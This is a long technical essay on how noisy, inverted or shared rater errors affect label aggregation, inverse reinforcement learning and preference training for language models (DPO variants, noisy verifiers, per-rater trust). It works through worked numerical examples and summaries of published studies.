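J₃² = C₁₃C₂₃ / C₁₂.

If three raters have accuracies of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the first two agree on 68% of items, and each agrees with the third on 62%. The C values are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, so J₃² is 0.16 and J₃ is either 0.4 or −0.4. Accuracies of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 produce the same agreement rates, so these rates cannot distinguish fairly good raters from equally bad ones.

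The learner can now at least detect a rater who differs from the others. If only the third rater had swapped buttons, that rater's agreement with the other two would fall from 62% to 38%. A learner can thus sort informative raters into two groups, whose members tend to agree with their own group and disagree with the other, but it can't tell which group is right.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Real raters may miss good items more often than they pass bad ones, so each rater needs two separate error rates, α and β. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent values in the data. With one rater, there are three unknowns (the two error rates and the base rate) but only one independent value, the share of positive labels. Two raters give three values for five unknowns, and three raters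 give seven values for seven unknowns.

The standard way to solve for these unknowns comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which set out to estimate errors in patient records without knowing the patients' true condition. In one example, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The model gives each item a hidden true label and each rater fixed error rates. Its key assumption is that raters err independently of one another, given the true label (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019). A learner can fit the model in four steps.

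1. Guess each item's true label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate the base rate and each rater's α and β from them.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Walter and Irwig fitted such a model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had independently looked for pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lungs. The first column of figures below gives the published estimates, and the second gives their values after the mirror replacement.

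| | Estimate | Mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Men with the condition | 5.4% | 94.6% |
| Affected men missed by readers 1, 2 and 3 | 24%, 36%, 25% | 99%, 97%, 99% |
| Unaffected men marked positive by readers 1, 2 and 3 | 1%, 4%, 1% | 77%, 64%, 75% |

Both columns fit the readings equally well. Statisticians call this *label switching*, because the model has two hidden groups of men and the data don't determine which group has the disease. Anyone who knows about radiologists will reject the second column, but that knowledge doesn't come from the 1,692 sets of readings. Walter and Irwig's calculation reached the first column because they started it from the majority opinion, and it would have reached the second if they had started from the opposite.

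### Assuming that most raters beat chance

A method that starts from the majority opinion assumes that raters are right more often than wrong. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three usual versions of this assumption: every rater is right at least half the time, the average rater is, or one particular rater is. Bonald and Combes assume that the average J is above zero and that at least three raters are informative. *Snorkel* (2017) describes a system that creates training labels by combining many imperfect sources. Its error bound also requires an average accuracy above one half.

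When raters label equally many items, their average J equals the J of the whole pool. The assumption therefore presupposes what the learner was meant to determine, though it is often reasonable.

When the raters' average J is negative, modelling each rater's accuracy can give worse results than a simple count. Suppose six of ten raters read a scale upside down and are right 10% of the time, while the other four are right 90% of the time. The average J is −0.16, so a simple count inverts the ranking but shows only small gaps between options. A learner that assumes a positive average will conclude that the six are 90% accurate and the four are 10% accurate. It will then reverse the four good raters' labels, so that all ten usually support the wrong answer, and get more than 99% of items wrong.

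A pool near the boundary also needs many more items. In the hard case that Bonald and Combes analyse, two strong raters contradict two equally strong ones and everyone else is barely better than chance, so the weak raters have to settle which pair is right. The number of items required grows at least as fast as 1/b², where b is the sum of all the raters' J values, so halving b at least quadruples the number.

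A learner needs a similar assumption even if no two people label the same item. In *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*, Dekel and Shamir (2009) divide the examples randomly among "teachers", some of whom may be malicious and may collude. One classifier has to fit everybody's labels, so a teacher whose labels conflict with it has an unusually large influence on training, which their method limits. With 1,000 examples and 40 teachers, 10 of them malicious, their bound puts the probability that the limit affects no good teachers above 93%. But they have to assume that good teachers supply most of the data, since the problem would otherwise be "trivially impossible". If malicious teachers supplied most of it and labelled consistently, the good teachers' labels would be the ones that conflicted with the classifier.

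### Using outside information

A learner can use trusted labels to tell whether its noisy labels are inverted, without assuming that most of them are correct. Suppose the flip rate is either 0.3 or 0.7, and a trusted expert labels 25 items that already have noisy labels. Choosing 0.3 if the two sets of labels agree on most items, and 0.7 otherwise, is right about 98% of the time. If the possible rates are 0.45 and 0.55, the same reliability requires more than 400 trusted labels. When good and bad items have different error rates, the learner again has to compare the labels separately for each group.

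The check depends on the expert's accuracy, and the expert may make the same mistakes as the raters. It also measures an average J, which can look acceptable even when B ranks above A, as happened when labellers were harsh on A and lenient on B.

A developer can also test for inversion by adding a deliberately bad answer and an excellent one to the pool and seeing which scores higher. The test needs two options of known quality because one can't settle the sign of J. If A's true rate is known to be 0.8 and its observed rate is 0.60, the labels aren't an exact mirror, but they could still be inverted, since α = 0.45 and β = 0.8 also produce 0.60, with a J of −0.25. With two options whose known rates differ, and constant error rates, J is the gap between their observed rates divided by the gap between their true rates. However, planted options are usually easy to judge. Raters may recognise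 an absurd answer every time and still prefer a subtle falsehood to a dull truth, so the test would show a high J for the planted options and miss the inversion among the hard ones.

The least demanding form of outside information may be the identity of one rater who is right more than half the time. Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, studied websites that rely on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to find spam and abuse. They assumed that each user rates items correctly with a fixed but unknown probability. Without any knowledge of these probabilities, a site cannot do better than guess. If it can identify one such rater, it can estimate the quality of the items with an error that shrinks towards zero as ratings accumulate.

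The algorithm records each vote as +1 or −1 and builds a table of how similarly users rated each pair of items. The table's main pattern (its top eigenvector) gives each item a positive or negative number, which splits the items into two groups. Reversing every sign fits the table equally well but swaps which group is rated good and which is rated bad, so the algorithm keeps whichever version agrees better with the trusted user's votes. It doesn't require that user's accuracy as an input.

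The site can still choose the wrong sign by chance. Suppose the other votes have correctly divided the items into two groups. Each of the trusted user's votes then acts like a juror's vote in Condorcet's theorem. If the user is right 51% of the time, 101 votes give the correct sign only 58% of the time, and the site would need about 10,000 votes to reach 98%. The site must also trust the right user, since an account with a long record of good votes may have changed hands.

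### Errors that all raters share

All methods that compare raters can fail when the raters share a mistake. Suppose every rater in effect judges whether an answer is fluent, and is right about fluency 90% of the time, but the correct label matches fluency on only 40% of items. Any two raters then agree 82% of the time, and a Dawid–Skene learner that assumes competent raters will estimate that each rater is 90% accurate. Each is actually right 42% of the time, and the consensus of a large group is right 40% of the time.

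Adding more raters won't reveal the mistake. Four raters give fifteen independent numbers for nine unknowns, and Walter and Irwig note that the extra six allow a test of how well the model fits. This model would pass, because the raters' errors about fluency are independent. The learner has recovered fluency as the hidden label, and nothing in the ratings distinguishes it from quality.

A trusted rater who always judges quality correctly would disagree with the consensus on 60% of items. The moderation algorithm would then reverse every verdict and favour clumsy answers, raising its accuracy from 40% to 60%. One trusted rater only lets the algorithm choose between the consensus and its opposite, and here neither reliably matches quality.

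Milder departures from the model also matter. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) considers two kinds of item and two groups of raters, with each group expert on one kind and ignorant of the other. A single set of error rates per rater can't describe these raters, and plain majority voting does better than Dawid–Skene.

### A goal or its opposite

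The mirror problem also arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. It looks for a reward function, a numerical description of someone's goals, that would explain their behaviour. An earlier online essay, *Goal completion*, suggested separating preferences from mistakes partly by looking for the simplest explanation. In its example, a pilot is trying to dock at a space station. If the pilot accelerates the wrong way and immediately tries to undo it, the simplest explanation is a slip. An overconfident pilot would instead keep following a bad plan and correct it only at the end.

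Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity alone isn't enough to infer a person's preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which represents how the person turns goals into actions, rationally or not. The observed behaviour is p(R). With a strange enough planner, any reward function can produce any behaviour, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. A learner that picks the wrong one can do at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

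Some of the strange explanations are also simple. A person might want nothing and just follow a fixed list of actions, or might want only to do whatever they in fact do. The most important explanation here is that the person has the opposite goal. The planner −p is defined to treat any reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. For example, a strong chess player could want to win and choose moves well, or could want to lose and always choose the move that p would choose to win. Negating both the reward and the planner corresponds to replacing q, α and β with their mirror values.

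Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Negating both takes only a few extra instructions in any reasonable programming language, so the original and negated pairs have programs of nearly the same length. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible goal or as roughly rational behaviour, and that no amount of observation can supply these assumptions.

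### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the same argument would also count against physics. A physicist could explain every event in history by an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists the events in order, yet most people still trust simplicity to find the real laws. But physicists can test a theory by its predictions, whereas R and −R predict the same behaviour. The sign of electric charge is a convention, and physics would work as well if electrons were called positive and protons negative, but someone who means to help the chess player can't treat the sign of R that way, because it determines whether to offer good advice or bad.

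A stronger reply questions the claim that the true planner and reward are more complicated than the strange alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann show that human biases are complicated, but this doesn't establish that a simpler program produces the same behaviour. If people do pursue goals through a biased planner, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain that planner and those goals. The paper offers this claim only as an informal conjecture, so the objection identifies a real gap. The objection is much weaker against the opposite goal, for which the paper has a proof.

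A strict preference for simplicity doesn't settle whether the reward is R or −R. Although −R takes an extra negation to write, engineers describe the same task either as maximising a reward or as minimising a loss, and neither program has to be longer. A learner that finds a short program minimising some quantity therefore can't tell from it whether the person wants that quantity or is trying to avoid it.

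A learner can also use what people say they want, but only if it assumes that people usually tell the truth about their goals. Someone who says "I should be exercising instead of watching television" seems to reveal both a goal and a failure to pursue it. But speech is also behaviour, so an agent that perversely worked against its goals would misreport them too. Assuming that people are usually truthful is modest, much like assuming that raters are right more often than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people share assumptions of this kind, which would explain why they often agree about what others want. Even after fixing the sign, the learner would still have to work out which particular actions are mistakes.

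### When people learn to call what they want bad

Reports of preferences are least reliable when people can be punished for honest ones. Primatologists have described subordinate male chimpanzees that hide signs of arousal when a dominant male appears. Some critics of restrictive moral codes argue that threats can also make humans believe that what is forbidden is wrong. On this account, a person taught from childhood that sex is dirty will sincerely call it bad while still wanting it, and may find the shame hard to lose even after marrying. Such a code can persist because people don't fully obey it and so still have children.

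If the critics are right, the code raises the missed-good rate α for the things people most want, while leaving other labels fairly accurate. Because this error depends on the option, it can meet the swap condition. People brought up under the same code also share the error and will agree with each other, so surveying more of them won't help.

The main objection is that restrictive teaching can be right. A child who wants to eat sweets all day, or an adult tempted to try heroin, may have the wrong label, and the people who forbid it may know from others' experience what harm it does. Even clumsy or coercive teaching can convey something that a person would accept after learning more. A learner that reversed every label that sounded like a prohibition would therefore invert some correct labels.

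Both sides accept that some teaching is harmful and some is wise, but they disagree about how often each occurs and whether anyone can tell them apart. The critics suggest looking at results, such as whether people who accept a rule do better in the relevant part of life, or whether breaking it leads to learning or to cycles of shame and indulgence. This resembles checking labels against options of known quality. But the same rule can have opposite results. One person raised in a strict religious home may marry happily and feel no shame, while another from a less strict home breaks the rule and feels guilty for years. Both sides rely mostly on such cases, and neither can reliably observe what people would want if nobody had pressed them.

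## Correcting a ranking for label errors

People who are ashamed or afraid to answer honestly may give a false answer or none, and an interviewer usually can't tell how often this happens. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed that respondents add errors at a rate the researcher knows, so that the researcher can subtract them from the total. The same subtraction works for any labels with known error rates. However, it often leaves the ranking unchanged, and it can invert a correct ranking if the assumed error rates are wrong.

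### Subtracting errors at a known rate

Suppose each respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. With probability 0.7 it stops at "I belong to the group", and otherwise at "I don't belong to the group". The respondent says only whether the statement is true, so a "yes" can come from a member or a non-member. If q is the share of people who belong to the group, both error rates are 0.3 and the share of "yes" answers is g = β + Jq. Solving for q gives

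q = (g − β)/J.

If 38% of respondents answer "yes", the estimate is (0.38 − 0.3)/0.4, or 20%.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by J also multiplies the sampling error by 1/J, so the variance grows as 1/J². With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. The researcher needs about nine times as many people for the same precision.

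A learner can apply the formula to each option's observed good rate. When labellers missed 40% of good cases, the observed rates were 0.48 for A and 0.36 for B. Dividing both by 0.6 recovers the true rates of 0.8 and 0.6, so both options again pass a cut-off of one half. A ranks ahead of B both before and after the correction. When error rates are constant and J is positive, the formula subtracts the same number from every share and divides by the same positive number, so it can't change a counting learner's order, even if chance has reversed that order.

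The correction can change the order if error rates differ between options and the learner knows those rates. In the example with harsh labels for A and lenient ones for B, the observed rates were 0.50 and 0.66. Correcting with each option's error rates gives (0.50 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8 for A and (0.66 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.6 for B, which puts A first again.

Correcting with a wrong estimate of J can invert a ranking that was right in the raw labels. Suppose both error rates are 0.45, so the observed rates are 0.53 for A and 0.51 for B. A developer who believes the error rates are 0.55 will use J = −0.1, calculate true rates of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, and wrongly rank B above A.

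### Correcting the loss

A model trained on features often has only one label per item, so it has no observed rate to correct. Natarajan and colleagues (2013) correct the training loss instead. Let L_good be the loss if an item's label is "good" and L_bad the loss if it is "bad". They replace these with

- [(1 − β) L_good − α L_bad] / J for a recorded "good",
- [(1 − α) L_bad − β L_good] / J for a recorded "bad".

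A truly good item gets the first value with probability 1 − α and the second with probability α. In the average over these two cases, the L_bad terms cancel and leave L_good. The same holds for bad items, so the average corrected loss on noisy labels equals the average loss on clean ones.

A truly good item with a score of 2 has a logistic loss of 0.13 on a clean label. With α = β = 0.3, the corrected loss is −1.37 if the recorded label is "good" and 3.63 if it is "bad", which averages 0.13 when weighted by the label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The wide gap between the two values reflects the added variance described earlier. The corrected logistic loss also has no lower limit, so a network that memorises its training labels can keep reducing the loss by making its scores more extreme. Northcutt, Wu and Chuang note in *Learning with Confident Examples* that the corrected version of some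 other losses may also stop being convex, which makes it harder to minimise.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) applied this correction to DPO. DPO gives each answer an implicit score, proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the chatbot is to write the answer now than before training. It then minimises the logistic loss on the winner's score minus the loser's, as a Bradley–Terry learner would. For a score difference z and a flip rate ε, the corrected loss in *robust DPO* is

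ln(1 + e^−z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

The added term pushes the winner's and loser's scores apart with constant force, however confident the model already is. For the running pair at ε = 0.3, plain, robust and conservative DPO all rank A first, but they fit different win rates. Plain DPO fits the recorded rate of 59%, while robust DPO recovers the true rate of 73%. Conservative DPO, an older method that treats each label as slightly uncertain, fits 54%, which is further from the true rate than plain DPO's result.

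For other comparison data, the correction can repair the order. In the earlier example, a flip rate of 0.1 wrongly put X above W. With enough data, robust DPO's loss would recover their true leads over Z, 4.60 points for W and 4.39 for X, and rank W first. With little data, the correction may fail. For example, if W wins 91 of 100 recorded comparisons with Z, the corrected win rate is over 100%, which no finite score can fit.

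*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) tested these losses on simulated comparisons where the true preference was a weighted sum of features and 10% to 40% of the labels were flipped at random. Compared with plain DPO, the robust loss cut the average relative error in the weights from 0.63 to 0.41. But the ranking depends on the direction of the weights, and the angle between the learned and true weights stayed at about 22 degrees. The correction therefore improved the size of the scores but not their order. On data with no flips, the robust loss raised the relative error from 0.16 to 0.45, because its settings assumed that some labels were wrong.

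### Estimating the error rates

Unless a survey uses a spinner to set α and β, they have to be estimated. Northcutt et al.'s method, *rank pruning*, estimates them using only the noisy labels.

1. Train a model to predict the probability that an item's recorded label is "good", using other items' labels.
2. Average these predictions over the items labelled "good". Treat every item above that average as truly good, and take the share of them labelled "bad" as the estimate of α.
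3. Average the predictions over the items labelled "bad". Treat every item below that average as truly bad, and take the share of them labelled "good" as the estimate of β.
4. Use the estimates to calculate how many labels of each kind are wrong, remove that many of the least plausible ones, and retrain on the rest.

With perfect predictions and unlimited data, the estimates are exact if every item is clearly good or clearly bad. Otherwise, the method can count close calls as label errors. Suppose half the labels are for A and half for B, and all are correct. The two averages are then 0.71 and 0.67, so the method treats A as certainly good and B as certainly bad. It estimates α at 0.2 and β at 0.6, although both are actually zero.

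Northcutt and colleagues prove that the estimates can be too high but never too low. On images of handwritten digits, a simple model's estimates of α were off by about 0.1 on average. When the labels missed no good items but 80% of the recorded "good" labels were false, the average estimate was 0.38. The pruning step can still work well. With half of the positive images mislabelled and half of the recorded positives false, a neural network distinguished the digit 1 from other digits with an error of 0.25%.

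Rank pruning can't detect an inversion, because it assumes α + β < 1 and treats the items with the most "good" labels as the good ones. If the true error rates were both 0.9, it would estimate them at about 0.1 and swap the good and bad items.

A small set of trusted labels avoids this assumption, but the estimate of J may be imprecise when J is near zero. If both error rates are 0.45, estimates from 100 trusted good items and 100 trusted bad ones will give J the wrong sign about 7% of the time, and applying the correction in those cases will invert the ranking. When the estimate is this uncertain, it is safer to leave the order alone and use the trusted labels only to set the cut-off, unless there is separate evidence of an inversion.

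### Appealing to a second checker

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies labels from automatic checkers that mark a model's mathematics answers. It cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. α, the share of correct answers that are rejected, also depends on how many answers the checker rejects. If 38% of rejected answers and all accepted answers are correct, a checker that rejects 500 of 1,000 answers rejects 190 of the 690 correct ones, so α is 28%. If it rejects 900, α is 77%.

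To estimate α during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the answers rejected by the first checker to a small language model, which can overturn the rejections. Suppose the first checker passes 400 answers and rejects 600, and the model overturns 15 of a sample of 60. That suggests the first checker missed 150 good answers among the 600, so α is about 150/550, or 27%. This calculation assumes that every pass is correct, and it depends on the model's accuracy. If the model overturns every wrong rejection but also a tenth of the correct ones, the estimate rises to 33%.

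The paper's *backward correction* replaces each reward r with (r − β)/J. At α = β = 0.3, a pass becomes 1.75 and a fail −0.75. At 0.45, they become 5.5 and −4.5, so each answer has much more influence on training. In GRPO, the correction has no effect if it comes before the normalisation step, because subtracting the group's average removes β and dividing by the standard deviation removes a positive J. Cai and colleagues therefore feed the corrected values directly into the model's update.

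Their *forward correction* needs only α. It multiplies the update for a passed answer by α and the update for a failed one by α − 1. These multipliers average to zero for a truly good answer and −J for a truly bad one. Training therefore leaves good answers alone on average and makes bad ones rarer if J is positive. The formula doesn't include β, but β still affects the sign of J. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.7, J is −0.1, and training would make bad answers more common.

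Cai and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. They report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards, and that the forward version was more stable at high error rates. Zhu and Kang tested such a correction, as described earlier, and found no recovery. The results may differ because Zhu and Kang's wrong answers came from the model itself, while the correction assumes that error rates don't depend on an answer's content. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas leave some bias when this assumption fails, but report that both corrections also held up in tests with more complicated errors.

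### A flip rate for every pair

*Flip-aware DPO*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, predicts each pair's flip rate with a logistic regression. For the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the model and their implicit scores, the regression uses the average of the two answers and the size of the difference. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability p of being better, the loss is

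−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

The method first fits the flip-rate regression in a warm-up stage, using what the chatbot has learned early in training. It then alternates between updating the regression and the chatbot.

The estimated flip rate ε changes how strongly each label affects training. Suppose the model gives the recorded winner a 10% chance of being better. Plain DPO would update with a strength of 0.9. Flip-aware DPO reduces this to 0.21 at ε = 0.2, ignores the label at ε = 0.5, and updates in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.07 at ε = 0.8.

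If the estimated flip rates are right, the method can correct for raters who tire of long or difficult answers, but not for raters who prefer longer answers. These raters make errors only when the worse answer is longer, and the regression can't represent this because it uses the size of the length difference, not which answer is longer. If the longer answer is better half the time and raters always choose it, the best single estimate of the flip rate for these pairs is ε = 0.5. The method would then discard all the labels for these pairs, including the half that are correct.

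Correcting for label errors can also reverse honest labels. For any group of pairs with the same features, a low flip rate with one true preference fits the labels as well as a high flip rate with the opposite preference. Which explanation the model favors depends on what it has learned from other pairs. Suppose specialists judge long technical answers by different standards from those people apply to short ones. If the model has learned mainly from short answers, it may conclude that most of the specialists' labels are flipped.

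### Raters with negative trust

When a rater's errors are consistent, it makes sense to estimate reliability for the person. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a reward model together with one trust value t for each rater. The probability that a rater prefers the first option to the second is

1 / (1 + e^−t(R₁ − R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the options' rewards. A positive t means that the learner follows the rater, and a value near zero means that it ignores them. A negative t reverses their labels, so a hostile rater who always picks the worse option becomes useful.

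As in the mirror result, reversing every reward and every trust value gives the same predictions. To choose between the two orientations, the method starts with equal positive trust in every rater and all rewards at zero, so the first update follows the majority. Raters who disagree with these rewards then lose trust, and those who disagree consistently end up with negative trust. The table shows how often training learned the right orientation in 200 simulated runs for each group.

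| Simulated raters | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten raters, the method found the right orientation about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones, and roughly half the time when the numbers were equal. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last column to the arbitrary direction of the random starting rewards. An arbitrary direction would explain rates near one half, but not a rate of 18%.

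The method was also used to train simulated robots, with three reliable raters and one hostile one. When the task was sweeping an object into a hole, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when trained on the true reward. It barely learned the task under an otherwise similar method that treated all raters as equally reliable. On a walking task with two reliable raters, two random ones and one hostile one, the average score after 500 comparisons was 533. Replacing the hostile rater with a third random one lowered the score to 263, because random labels contain no information to recover. That comparison rests on five runs per group, and all the raters were simulated.

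The method assumes that the majority is right. In the bottom row of the table, it gives the one reliable rater negative trust and reverses that rater's labels. It would do much the same to an honest minority with different tastes. If 60% of raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, it can give the second group negative trust and count their votes for B as votes for A, making the raters appear unanimous. A minority that disagrees on only one topic may keep a positive trust value, because a single value covers all of a person's labels. Hosseini and colleagues leave situation-dependent trust to future work.

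### A weight for every label

*Reliability-weighted DPO* (Luo et al., October 2026) gives each comparison a weight equal to the probability that its label matches the true preference. A label with a weight of 1 counts normally, one with a weight of ½ has no effect, and one with a weight of 0 counts as the opposite label. The method requires neither rater identities nor a model of why labels flip.

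Luo and colleagues' method starts with plain DPO training, lowers the weights of labels that the model strongly contradicts, retrains with the new weights, and repeats. If every weight could change freely, the data would fit equally well with all the labels reversed, so the method adds a penalty for lowering a weight. The penalty keeps most weights at 1 but stops growing at some point, so strong enough evidence can still push a weight to 0.

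A single label gives little evidence about whether it was flipped. Even someone who knew the true scores could not always tell a flipped label from a correct one that favors the lower-scoring option. In the running pair, B wins 27% of comparisons before any labels are flipped, so if flipped and unflipped labels were equally likely, the best possible test would be wrong 27% of the time. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every flip among n comparisons requires score gaps of about ln n. For 20,000 comparisons, that is a gap of about ten points, at which the lower-scoring option wins only about once in 20,000 comparisons without a label error.

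The size of the gap mattered in the same way in their simulations. The researchers flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only pairs whose true score gap exceeded a given minimum. In a setting meant for recovering flips, the method reversed 27% of the flipped labels when the minimum was 1.5 points, 37% at 2.5, 56% at 3.5 and 85% at 4.5. Of the labels it reversed, 98% to 99% had been flipped. When the researchers instead tuned the method to best fit clean validation data, it mostly lowered weights without reversing labels.

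The method improved the ranking only for some kinds of label flips. With random flips, the angle error was about 22 degrees, the same as with plain DPO. When only pairs at least 3.5 points apart were flipped, the method reduced the error from 8.6 to 5.3 degrees. When flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution, it reduced the error from 34 to 32 degrees on average, and no method found the right direction at a flip rate of 40%.

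Luo and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons, some with randomly flipped labels. Another model compared its answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. The conservative and robust versions of DPO were given the true flip rate.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
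|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Reliability weighting kept the win rate steady as flips increased, but probably not mainly by finding the flipped labels. In these runs, it reversed no labels and lowered the weights of 30% to 31% of the flipped ones and 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO, which blends each label with its reverse, spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs and did just as well. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels had been flipped. They may help partly by limiting the influence of any label to which the model assigns a low probability.

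The method assumes that the pattern plain DPO learns first is roughly right. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a minority of flipped labels can mislead it if they all follow the same rule, because the first fit may learn that rule and later rounds stay close to it. For instance, if raters always choose flattery, the model learns to predict that choice, and their labels keep their full weight.

If the model learns the majority's preference with enough confidence, the method will treat honest labels that contradict it as mistakes. In the college-advice example, these are the labels of the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. In the setting that allows reversals, the method can count those labels as evidence for leaving the grant out.
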